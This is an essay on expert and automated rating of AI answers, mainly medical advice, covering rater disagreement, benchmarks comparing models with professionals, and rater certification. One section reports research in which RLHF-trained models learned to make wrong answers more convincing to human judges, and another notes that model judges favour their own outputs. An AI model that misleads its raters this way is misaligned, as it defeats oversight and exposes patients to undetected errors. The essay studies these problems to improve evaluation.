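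There are good arguments against keeping every split, though. A rater's mistake or a vague criterion can also produce a vote of seven to three, and a model gains nothing by learning to imitate confusion. Small panels also give a poor picture of professional opinion. If one of three doctors objects to an answer, the share of the profession who would object could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Nor does a split among dermatologists over a mole give the chance that it is cancerous, since a biopsy could show that the three in the minority were right. Developers should therefore fix the avoidable causes of disagreement first, and keep the split if the experts still disagree.

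Another approach is to decide whose disagreement should count. Coyne describes "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Their system models each annotator separately, so a developer can specify which groups should decide and in what proportions. For example, a developer could ask how a jury split evenly between cancer specialists and palliative care doctors would rate advice about stopping chemotherapy.

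This makes the choice of jury visible, which is better than hiding it in a majority vote. But a developer could try several juries and report the one that rates its model highest, so it should choose the jury before seeing the results. It also shouldn't use a jury to settle whether a dose is lethal.

### Whose judgment is it?

Coyne distinguishes between raters as extensions of the designer, as sources of evidence, and as authorities. This distinction is useful for deciding what to do when experts disagree.

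| Role of the raters | Example | What to do with a split |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the model sound formal or excited? | Let the designers decide |
| Giving evidence about a fact | Is this dose correct? | Find out who is right, usually with a single verdict |
| Giving evidence about people's views | Is this word offensive? | Keep the percentages |
| Exercising authority for the public | Should the model take a side in a political dispute? | Use a fair procedure, such as a vote by a representative group |

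He recommends separating the questions that raters answer and treating each one according to its role. This is especially useful for professional advice, which often mixes facts with values. Doctors can estimate how likely a drug is to prevent a stroke or cause a serious bleed, but their profession doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk a patient should accept. A single rating of whether the advice is "good" therefore combines disagreements about the likely effects with disagreements about acceptable risk.

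If a developer overrules its doctors whenever they object and then advertises that independent doctors approved the model, it makes the decisions but shifts responsibility for them to the doctors. Keeping the original votes, as clinical committees do, would make this easier to detect.

Coyne thinks a single verdict is usually enough for factual questions. That is reasonable if a mistake in either direction does the same damage. But if one mistake is much worse than the other, the developer also needs to know how likely each answer is to be right.

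### When a minority should prevail

Suppose again that missing a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If p is the probability that the answer is harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of 20p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is better when:

20p > 1 − p, so p > 1/21, or about 4.8%

This doesn't mean that the developer should act on every objection, because the share of doctors who object is not the probability of harm.

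Suppose 5% of answers are harmful, and one of three doctors objects to an answer. If each doctor is right 90% of the time on both harmful and safe answers, and their errors are independent, the chance that the answer is harmful is 0.6%. The developer should accept the answer, because the objection is probably a false alarm.

Now suppose the danger is easy to overlook, such as a missing referral. Each doctor catches half of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If one doctor objects and two approve, the chance that the answer is harmful is 12.7%. Letting it through has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 0.9 for blocking it, so the developer should follow the one doctor who objected and block the answer.

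The table gives the total cost of each rule for 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful.

| Block the answer if | Doctors who are 90% accurate | Doctors who overlook half of the harms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doctor objects | 258 | 260 |
| At least two object | 55 | 507 |
| All three object | 272 | 875 |

A majority vote is the best rule for the first group of doctors, but for the second it leads to nearly twice as much loss as acting on a single objection. The developer can't choose the right rule without knowing how often its raters miss harms and how often they raise false alarms, which is another reason to measure the two rates separately on gold questions.

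A majority is also weaker evidence when its members share errors. Suppose the two doctors who approved the answer are 90% accurate but relied on the same guideline, so their two approvals count as only one. That approval and the one objection cancel out, leaving the original 5% chance of harm. This is just above the threshold, so the developer should block the answer or, better, ask someone who doesn't rely on that guideline.

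The result also depends on the 20-to-1 ratio. Blocking a safe answer can do harm if the patient needed the advice, which NOHARM illustrates with a hypothetical doctor who did nothing. If a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to one in six, or about 17%, and the answer with a 12.7% chance of harm should go through.

Doctors can estimate both kinds of harm, but comparing them is partly a question of values. The developer should therefore publish the ratio it chose and its reasons before rating begins, so that patients and regulators can challenge it.

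## Can experts still rate models that outperform them?

When raters disagree, a developer can ask a better expert. That stops working once the model knows more than anyone available to rate it.

A test built on expert answers marks a model wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts, even if the model is right. Suppose experts answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. The model will match the experts on only 86% of questions, so it will seem to be wrong almost three times as often as it is. When they disagree, the model will be right about two thirds of the time. A perfect model would score 90%, and a model could score 100% only by repeating all the experts' mistakes, so training a model on the experts' verdicts rewards it for repeating them.

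### How models compare with professionals

In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's instead of using an answer key. The two pieces are unlabelled, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By 23 April 2026, the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Experts therefore preferred the professional's work in only about 15% of the comparisons with GPT-5.5.

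OpenAI's later announcements omitted this figure. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave Elo ratings on a related test. These ratings rank models but don't show how often they beat a professional. In October, EconoTimes (2026) reported that the announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score.

Models do less well on work that comes without full instructions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch expects of people. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Epoch's tasks require a model to find the context, whereas GDPval supplies it. Raters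 mostly judge self-contained answers, where models are strongest.

Models have outscored doctors on at least one demanding medical test, HealthBench Professional, which grades answers against criteria written by doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that when OpenAI released the test in April 2026, doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0. By 9 July, OpenAI listed scores of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 for Claude Fable 5.

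OpenAI built this test, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers, which may have helped OpenAI's models. But about a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in AI models, which should have made the models look worse.

### Doctors with and without AI

Wu and colleagues tested how much AI helps doctors on the NOHARM cases. In April 2026, they had 101 American generalist physicians each write plans for six cases. The doctors used ordinary references without AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any tools they liked for two. The order varied between doctors. An automated judge scored all 606 plans on NOHARM's harm-weighted scale.

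The doctors did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason, according to the chat transcripts, is that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added all of its suggestions, the combined plans would have outscored both their original plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The doctors must therefore have known some things that were missing from the model's suggestions.

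Some doctors ignored the AI when it was available, and those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The score gap between users and non-users was larger than the gap between the randomly assigned groups. However, doctors chose whether to use the AI, so those who did may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

The doctors' omissions may also look worse than they were. The automated judge often counted an action as missing if a doctor had implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors may not have considered part of their job.

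### Writing an answer and judging one

These doctors wrote plans rather than grading answers, so the trial doesn't show how well they would rate GPT-5.4. A doctor who left out a good suggestion may have thought it was wrong, thought it was too obvious to write down, or never read it. Only the first would make the doctor a poor rater. Researchers could test their rating directly by asking the same doctors to score each of the model's suggestions and comparing their scores with the specialists'.

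Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A doctor who would not have thought of a rare drug interaction can look it up once an answer mentions it. NOHARM's rating process relied on this. The researchers asked eight AI models for good and bad actions in each case and condensed their 17,278 suggestions into 4,249. The physicians who rated these only had to recognise a good action, even if they would not have proposed it.

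HealthBench Professional shows the same gap between recognising a good answer and producing one. Doctors wrote its criteria, but other doctors who answered the questions scored less than half of the available points.

This advantage disappears when an answer leaves out something it should include. To notice that an urgent referral is missing, the rater has to think of it unprompted, which takes the same knowledge as writing the plan. Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, so raters are likely to be worst at catching the most common kind of severe error.

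A second answer can help raters see what the first one lacks. When Tamber and colleagues asked annotators to compare two AI responses, the annotators' judgments about omissions depended largely on information in the other response. They marked 16.5% of responses as leaving something out and agreed with one another 75.8% of the time, mostly that nothing was missing. Even with a second response for comparison, when one annotator reported an omission, another confirmed it only about 27% of the time. The annotators were not experts, though, and had not seen all the information available to the AI.

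High approval from experts is therefore hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that doctors tested 6,924 conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians before its launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That same approval rate would result if 0.4% of responses were bad and the doctors caught them all, if 0.8% were bad and they caught half, or if 4% were bad and they caught one in ten.

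### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Raters may also find it harder to spot a model's mistakes after the model has trained on human feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers before and after this kind of training, giving them three to ten minutes for each. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Rewarding the models for approval produced this effect without any instruction to deceive.

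Presentation also influenced GDPval's graders, who were professionals and should have been harder to fool because they spent over an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and was especially strong on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy. The graders were not necessarily wrong to reward layout, which is a legitimate part of professional work, but a win on GDPval does not prove that a model's work is accurate.

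The graders may also have recognised some of the models. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok's outputs sometimes included its own name.

Neither GDPval nor NOHARM repeated Wen and colleagues' comparison with professionals, so they can't show whether training has made the mistakes of newer models harder for experts to see.

### Automated judges

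If experts struggle to rate a model, a developer might use another model to do it. Automated judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

| Study | What they judged | Judge with experts | Experts with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues (PRBench) | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa 0.60 | Kappa 0.59 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | Which piece of work is better | 66% | 71% |
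| Wu and colleagues (NOHARM) | Whether an answer includes an action | Weighted kappa 0.80 | Weighted kappa 0.78 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a clinical answer is correct | Kappa 0.69 | Kappa 0.71 |

The PRBench and NOHARM judges had the easier job because they only had to check an answer against a list that already contained the experts' knowledge. The GDPval judge had to evaluate whole pieces of work, and it was the furthest behind the experts.

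The last row compares the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with the physicians' consensus, and each physician with the consensus of the others. Pairs of individual physicians agreed less well, with an average kappa of 0.61. Comparing the judge's 0.69 with that figure would wrongly suggest that the judge outperformed the physicians.

Results from MedHELM, Stanford University's set of medical tests for AI, are similar. A jury of AI models agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.47 versus 0.43).

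None of this proves that the judges are accurate. Suppose 20% of answers contain a mistake so plausible that every expert accepts it. On the rest, each expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two experts will agree on about 86% of all answers, although each is right on only 72%. An automated judge that accepts the same mistakes, and is otherwise as accurate as the experts, will also agree with them 86% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with an expert only 72% of the time, so a developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would reject the perfect one.

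Automated judges also have biases. Philipp and colleagues had five models both answer questions and judge the answers, and four of them rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. A developer should therefore use judges from several companies. Wu and colleagues did this as a check and found that judges based on Claude and Gemini still gave OpenAI's models the highest ratings.

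AI judges also rarely abstain. The German physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, whereas seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Two of the strongest judges gave a definite verdict every time. If an automated judge never abstains, the developer gets no warning about which verdicts need an expert.

### Helping experts rate stronger models

Developers can let raters use AI openly, as long as the raters record their own judgment first. Tamber and colleagues had annotators submit their verdicts and reasons before showing them an AI summary of each response, with no judgment of which was better. The annotators could then revise their answers. This gives the developer the verdicts from both before and after the AI's help, which it wouldn't have if raters used AI secretly. On gold questions, the developer can count how many revisions correct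 a mistake and how many introduce one. The method can't catch an error that both the rater and the AI overlook, and raters who know help is coming may put less effort into their first verdict.

More time and better sources also help, but their benefit is limited. The doctors in HealthBench Professional had unlimited time and web access, but still scored well below the best models. Sources are probably more useful for checking an answer than for writing one, since the rater can look up the answer's specific claims. They can't help with a claim the rater has no reason to doubt or a question nobody has studied.

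Splitting an answer into claims makes each one easier to check. An expert who can't judge a whole treatment plan may still be able to confirm the dose, the cited guideline and the arithmetic. But a plan can be bad even if every claim in it is true, for example if it combines two treatments that are reasonable on their own but dangerous together. Checking many claims also gives the rater more chances to mark a correct claim as wrong.

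A rubric may also undervalue newer models, because it gives credit only for answers its authors anticipated. The eight models that helped write NOHARM's list of actions were older than many of the models now being tested, so a newer model could suggest a better action than any on the list and get no credit.

Judging models by outcomes avoids this problem because outcomes don't depend on what experts expected. A developer can reproduce a security flaw or use software to check a mathematical proof. OpenAI says that an internal version of GPT-5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, a topic in combinatorics, and that the proof was then verified in the proof checker Lean. A person still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians care about.

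Outcomes are much less useful in medicine and law. Patients can recover despite bad advice, and nobody sees what would have happened under a different plan. Severe harm is also rare. If better advice cut its rate from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would probably have replaced the model before the trial ended.

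The remaining option is for a person and a machine to rate every answer separately and for experts to review only the disagreements. *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an exam in which 240 medical students interviewed people playing patients. An examiner and a DeepSeek model each scored 8,405 checklist items. They agreed on 89.5%, and three experts rescored the other 882 without seeing either score.

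The experts reached a majority verdict on 818 of the disputed items. The model's scores matched that verdict on 65.5% of these items, and the examiners' scores matched it on 27.9%. The examiners had mostly been too generous. Where the experts gave no marks, the model had also given none 69.3% of the time, and the examiners 26.1%. However, the experts and the model both worked from written transcripts, while the examiners had scored the interviews live, so the comparison may have favoured the model.

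Sending only disagreements to experts cut their workload by about 90%. To estimate how many mistakes the examiners and the model shared, Feng and colleagues also had experts check a random tenth of the agreed items. The experts confirmed 99.1% of those scores, which suggests about 68 shared errors in the whole exam, far fewer than the examiners made on the disputed items alone.

This is a good result for a fairly simple task, since deciding whether a student asked about allergies takes little specialist knowledge. On a harder question, the rater, the model and the experts could all rely on the same outdated guideline, and the experts' check would then confirm the mistake.

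## What would a rater certificate have to prove?

A rater who passes one developer's tests may have to be tested again by the next. A certificate could make retesting unnecessary, but its value would depend on who issued it and what they tested.

### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | Who decides | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Professional licence | A regulator | The holder may practise medicine, law or another profession |
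| Vendor's badge | A company that trains or supplies raters | The holder finished the company's course or passed its test |
| Admission to a project | The developer or its contractor | The holder met the standard for one task and one rubric |
| Independent certificate | A body with no stake in who passes | The holder met a published standard for a defined kind of work |

A medical licence doesn't show that a doctor will notice what a fluent AI answer leaves out. A vendor's badge may come from a more relevant test, but the vendor earns more when more of its raters qualify.

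Being admitted to a project is the best evidence that a rater is qualified for that project, but it means little to outsiders. For example, the annotators of scientific images had to match a group of senior annotators, so another developer would need to know how good the senior annotators were before relying on the result.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 asks of certifiers

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people in any occupation. An accreditation body checks that a certification body meets the standard, and the certification body then examines candidates. ISO (2026) published the third edition in March. IAS (2026), an accreditation body, will suspend any certifier it oversees that has not moved to the new edition by 27 March 2029.

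ISO (2025) set out the detailed requirements in a public draft. The final edition has almost the same clause headings, though its wording may differ.

Under the draft, a certifier needs a separate scheme, or set of rules, for each category of work. Experts must help develop the scheme, and no interested group may dominate. The certifier must analyse the job, identify the competence each task requires and match the exam to that competence. The certificate must state its scope, meaning the functions its holder can perform competently. "Medical AI rater" would be a poor scope because it covers too many different tasks. The US National Commission for Certifying Agencies also has standards on job analysis, exam security and conflicts of interest.

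Different versions of the exam must be comparable in content and difficulty, and the certifier must keep checking that they are. The certifier must also confirm candidates' identities, supervise the exam and keep out unauthorised aids, which for raters would include AI models. It may use AI, for example to mark answers, if experts validate the results and people oversee it. Anastasopoulos (2026), in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, adds that AI alone may not decide who gets a certificate.

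Training and certification are only partly separated, since the same company may do both if it controls the threat to its impartiality. It must not suggest that its own course makes the exam easier, or require that course when an equivalent exists. Whoever decides to certify a candidate must not have trained or examined them. The draft also allows a certifier to certify its own employees, with safeguards. A vendor that trains and supplies raters could therefore turn its own badge into an accredited certificate, so developers should ask who owns the certifier.

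Every certificate needs an expiry date. Before renewing a certificate, the certifier must confirm that the holder is still competent, and can't rely on the holder's declaration alone. The certifier also needs rules for suspending and withdrawing certificates, and must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is still valid. Candidates and holders can appeal, and people who did not make the original decision must decide or approve the outcome.

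These rules protect candidates well, but people who rely on the certificate also need evidence that certified people do better work than similar people without one. The draft requires assessments to be valid but does not explicitly require that evidence.

Most importantly, a rater certificate would have to prove that people who pass the exam judge answers more accurately than people who fail. A certifier could test this by giving hidden cases to everyone who takes the exam and comparing the two groups' error rates. Ricker-Pedley's study of essay raters worked this way, since all of them went on to score more essays whatever their test result. If people who pass miss 10% of dangerous answers and people who fail miss 20%, the certifier would need about 200 judgments of dangerous answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each rater judged several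 cases, because one person's judgments aren't independent.

### A certificate for grading advice on emergency symptoms

A certificate for people who grade AI advice on symptoms such as chest pain or sudden weakness on one side of the body might cover "judging whether written advice in English sends an adult to the right level of care quickly enough". The certificate should state that this scope excludes children, drug doses and spoken conversations.

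A current licence as a doctor, nurse or paramedic seems a sensible entry requirement, but requiring a specialist in emergency medicine might be a mistake. The best labeller on Google's glaucoma project was an optometrist, whom a similar rule would have excluded.

| What the exam tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Noticing a dangerous delay | Advice to book an appointment next week for signs of a stroke |
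| Noticing an omission | Advice on a minor head injury that leaves out the warning signs |
| Accepting safe advice | Sound advice on a cold, in hesitant language |
| Recognising missing information | Dizziness in a patient whose medicines the case doesn't list |
| Reporting doubt | A probability with every judgment |

The exam needs a limit on how many dangerous answers a rater can miss, as well as an overall pass mark. The certifier might include 61 dangerous answers and allow at most two misses. A rater who misses 10% of dangerous answers would then have a 5% chance of passing, compared with 41% for one who misses 5% and 88% for one who misses 2%. The exam would also need safe answers to measure false alarms. With 60 of these, and four minutes for each case, it would take about eight hours.

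If the 61 dangerous answers covered six kinds of emergency, there would be only about ten answers for each kind. The certificate could then cover a rater's performance on all six kinds combined, but not on a single kind, such as strokes.

How long a certificate should last would be a guess at first. In the *BMJ* trial, the benefit of training had disappeared after six months, so a five-year certificate would be hard to defend. One year seems reasonable, with earlier suspension if the holder loses their professional licence or does badly on hidden gold questions. A major change in emergency guidelines should trigger a short extra test. The draft requires certifiers to publish how they will check existing holders when a change to the scheme calls for more assessment.

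Monitoring between exams, which the draft calls surveillance, is optional. It may be the most useful part of certification for raters, but the results of hidden gold questions belong to developers. The certifier would need contracts that require developers to share the results, and developers might resist because the results also reveal how good their data is.

### What laws and standards require in late 2026

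The EU's AI Act regulates some of the work that raters do. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of high-risk AI systems must have suitable practices for annotating and labelling data, and their data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article sets no qualification for the people who label the data. Developers must also describe their labelling procedures, where relevant, in the system's technical documentation, according to the Commission's *Annex 4* page.

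The Act's rules on human oversight concern people other than raters. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that Article 14 requires the system's provider to build the tools for this oversight first. The overseer might be a nurse who can overrule a triage system but has never rated an answer for training. The Act requires the nurse to be competent but doesn't require a certificate.

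In July 2026 the EU also rewrote the Act's rule on AI literacy. Under the new text on EUR-Lex, companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply, but only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October.

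General-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini fall under a separate chapter of the Act. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers independent external evaluators for such models but does not create a certificate for those evaluators.

The US Food and Drug Administration has guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. It recommends that manufacturers describe the clinicians who set the reference standard, including their number and qualifications, and how they combined their judgments. It also covers the selection and training of the readers who help test the software. The guidance isn't binding, and it calls for documentation instead of certifying the readers.

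ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 international standard, gives organisations guidance on managing the quality of data for machine learning, including how to organise labelling, but it does not certify anyone.

China comes closest to certifying raters. Its labour ministry recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation in 2020 and issued a skill standard with five qualification levels the next year. The occupation includes annotating data and testing algorithms. Such a certificate may show that someone can label data properly, but not that they can recognise bad advice about a stroke.

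| Rule or standard | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Regulates the labelling process | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Requires documentation | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Requires competent overseers, without a certificate | Same dates |
| FDA imaging guidance | Recommends documentation | Not binding |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Guides the labelling process | Voluntary |
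| China's AI trainer standard | Supports certificates for individuals | In use |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Regulates bodies that certify people | Voluntary |

None of these makes a certificate a condition of rating AI answers.

### The case for certification

ISO argues that its standard helps countries and industries recognise one another's certificates, which makes it easier for people to move between jobs. Raters who work for several developers could benefit too. A rater working for four developers would spend 32 hours on four separate eight-hour exams, but only 12 on one shared exam and an hour's test on each developer's rubric. By sharing the cost, developers could also fund a longer exam and better answer keys than any of them would fund alone.

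The saving disappears if developers don't trust the certificate and repeat the whole exam. Certifiers therefore have another reason to publish evidence that the certificate predicts how well raters do real work.

Certification could also make raters more accountable. If one developer removes a rater for copying an AI model's verdicts, that rater can currently apply to another developer that knows nothing about it. A certifier could suspend the rater's certificate, and the right of appeal would protect honest raters better than an informal blacklist would. But this only works if developers report misconduct and check the register.

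### The objections

Case specificity is the hardest objection to answer. A certificate for one narrow task is weak evidence that a rater can do others, and broadening it may make it weak evidence for every task it covers. If a developer needed ten narrow certificates, each with an eight-hour exam, testing one rater for all of them would take 80 hours. Certification makes most sense for tasks that many developers share, which may include rating answers about emergency symptoms but not applying one company's rubric for legal memos.

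Tasks also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 within a few months of each other, and a certifier that tests raters on last year's models may miss the kinds of error that this year's models make. ISO's standard changes more slowly. Its previous edition dates from 2012, and certifiers have three years to adopt the new one. The standard governs only certifiers, who can update their own schemes more often, but each update needs new questions with reliable answers.

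Fees and unpaid exam time could keep good people out, especially in low-wage countries. The draft forbids certifiers from restricting access by imposing undue financial conditions or requiring membership of an association. It doesn't cap fees, so developers who want certified raters should expect to pay for the exam.

An exam may also narrow the range of views among raters. When candidates lose marks for disagreeing with the certifier's experts, those who pass will tend to think like the experts. This is harmless when the question is whether stroke symptoms need an ambulance, but harmful when it is how much risk an elderly patient should accept to stay at home. No certificate should test the latter question as though it had one right answer. Certification is also unsuitable for raters whose role is to represent the public.

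Finally, a valuable certificate gives people a reason to study the exam instead of the work. Suppose 30 of the 61 dangerous answers leak and candidates memorise them. A rater who misses 10% of the dangerous answers they haven't seen before would then have a 39% chance of passing, compared with 5% without the leak. The draft requires certifiers to consider the risk of reusing exam material, but for this exam the only good protection is to keep adding new cases. Even without leaks, a test may be a weak guide to everyday work, as PERFORMS is in breast screening.

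### Certifying the process and publishing the results

ISO accepts that other forms of qualification are sometimes more appropriate than certifying people. An independent auditor could instead certify how a developer chooses, tests and monitors its raters. *TechOps* (2025), which provides documentation templates for the AI Act, says that structured documentation supports audits. An auditor could check the records of hidden gold questions and disputed cases without examining every rater.

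A good process can still produce bad ratings, so the developer should publish results too. GDPval and PRBench already report how they recruited their experts and how well those experts agreed. A fuller disclosure for an invented panel that grades advice on emergency symptoms might look like this:

| What the developer publishes | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | 30 emergency doctors and 20 nurses, from four countries |
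| Selection | 125 applicants, of whom 50 passed |
| Dangerous answers caught | 540 of 600 hidden cases (90%) |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 60 of 1,200 hidden cases (5%) |
| Agreement when one rater flags a live answer | 46% |
| Live cases that went to adjudication | 10% |

Raters this accurate would produce the 46% if 5% of live answers were dangerous and the raters' errors were independent, so it is less alarming than it looks beside the 90%. A developer that published only one of these figures would mislead readers about its panel.

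The pooled results can also hide weak raters. Five of the 50 might have caught only 30 of their 60 dangerous answers while the other 45 caught 510 of 540, or 94%. The developer should publish the spread of individual scores, without names. On a very small panel, even that could identify someone, so the developer may have to show the scores to the auditor in confidence instead.

Developers could still make their raters look better by choosing easy gold questions. The auditor can prevent this by supplying some of the questions and keeping them secret. Supplying them takes the same expertise and flow of new cases as a certification exam, so it isn't necessarily cheaper. But it measures raters on the developer's own task while they are doing it. An individual certificate is most useful when a buyer can't see such results, for example when a hospital hires a few raters for a short project and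 has no time to collect its own.
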